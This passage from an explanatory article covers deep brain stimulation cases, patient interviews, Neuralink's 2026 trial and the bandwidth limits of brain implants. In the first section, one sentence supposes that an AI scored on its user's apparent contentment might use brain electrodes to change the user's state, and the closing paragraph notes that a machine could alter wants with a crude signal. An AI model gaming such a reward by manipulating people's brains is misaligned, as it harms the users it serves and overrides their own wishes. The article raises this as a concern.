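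One study had only one patient and the other had two, so it is hard to say how well these treatments work. But the appetite device detected a sign of a craving and weakened the craving, whereas a cursor or robot arm only helps a user get what they want. The doctors intended this change, while Mr B's love of Johnny Cash was a side effect.

The patients had asked for that change, so the device altered their desires in a way they already wanted. It also followed a rule that the doctors had set and could switch off. An AI scored on how content its user seemed might use the same electrodes very differently.

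Someone still has to decide how much stimulation is enough. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man with an implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As the doctors raised the voltage, he became happier, until he found the happiness overwhelming. They settled on a lower setting that treated his symptoms. The next day he asked them for a little more happiness, and they refused.

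When doctors ask a patient what he wants can also matter. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported on a man whose Parkinson's disease left him bedridden unless his stimulator was on, but the stimulation made him manic and unable to make sound decisions. The doctors turned it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital, and they followed his choice. This approach seems fair, and it worked because turning off the stimulator restored his earlier state of mind.

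### What users say

People with brain stimulators disagree about how the devices affect them. Klein and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and asked what they would think of a device that adjusted itself. The participants cared about keeping some control over it and about whether their feelings would still be authentic. "You just wonder how much is you anymore," one person with a stimulator for depression told researchers.

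In 2019, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely but did not stimulate the brain. One woman gained so much confidence from the warnings that she said the device "became me". Another participant became depressed and felt that the device had taken control away.

The woman's experience supports Musk's claim that a machine could come to feel like part of a person, even though her implant gave her little more information than whether a seizure was coming. But feeling that the device was part of her gave her no say over what happened to it. The company that made it ran out of money, and surgeons removed it although she wanted to keep it. She grieved for it afterwards.

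These interviews involved few people, all of them ill, and most had good reason to be grateful for anything that helped. Still, they show that a device that only provides information, without writing to the brain, can cause estrangement and change how people see themselves, for better or worse.

### Implants in late 2026

Neuralink announced its pivotal trial, LINK, on 25 November 2026. People with ALS may be eligible, according to the company's announcement and *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026). Silverman notes that the announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial. Other companies read similar signals in different ways. Synchron places its electrodes inside a blood vessel near the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but picks up less detail.

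Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it, except in some medical uses. Cochlear implants have restored hearing for decades, and a retinal implant from Science Corporation has let some people with damaged central vision read again. Both devices write sensations. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial of a vision implant as upcoming. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), the company also received a patent on 17 November for an interface made of living neurons, though a patent does not mean that the device exists. The neurons would grow into the brain from its surface, and a machine could control them with light.

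Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded and OpenAI has funded, is named after the idea of merging humans with AI. In January 2026, it proposed connecting with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes inserted into the tissue. This is a long-term research programme that does not yet offer a way to merge humans with AI.

Existing links are far slower than the one Musk wants. In 2024, Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second on Neuralink's own test of cursor control. The speech implant has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so each word can carry at most 17 bits. At 56 words a minute, that is no more than 16 bits per second, and the true figure is lower because most words are fairly predictable. The megabit per second Musk hopes for would be more than 60,000 times as fast as either implant.

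Besides lacking speed, present implants cannot record most of what happens deep in the brain. The hypothalamus lies several centimetres below the surface, while Neuralink's threads go a few millimetres into the cortex. Surgeons can reach deep regions with stimulating electrodes, but these have only a few contacts each. Present systems also don't learn their values from the person. The UCLA decoder kept adjusting to each participant's brain activity, but it learned what that person's signal for "left" looked like, not whether they wanted to go left.

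Changing a want takes much less information than expressing one. The depression device made at most one decision every few seconds, whether to stimulate, and that was apparently enough to lift a woman's mood for months. An implant like the speech decoder could let a paralysed woman ask in her own words for noodles without peanuts at half past seven, but a machine might need only a crude signal in the right place to make her less hungry for them.
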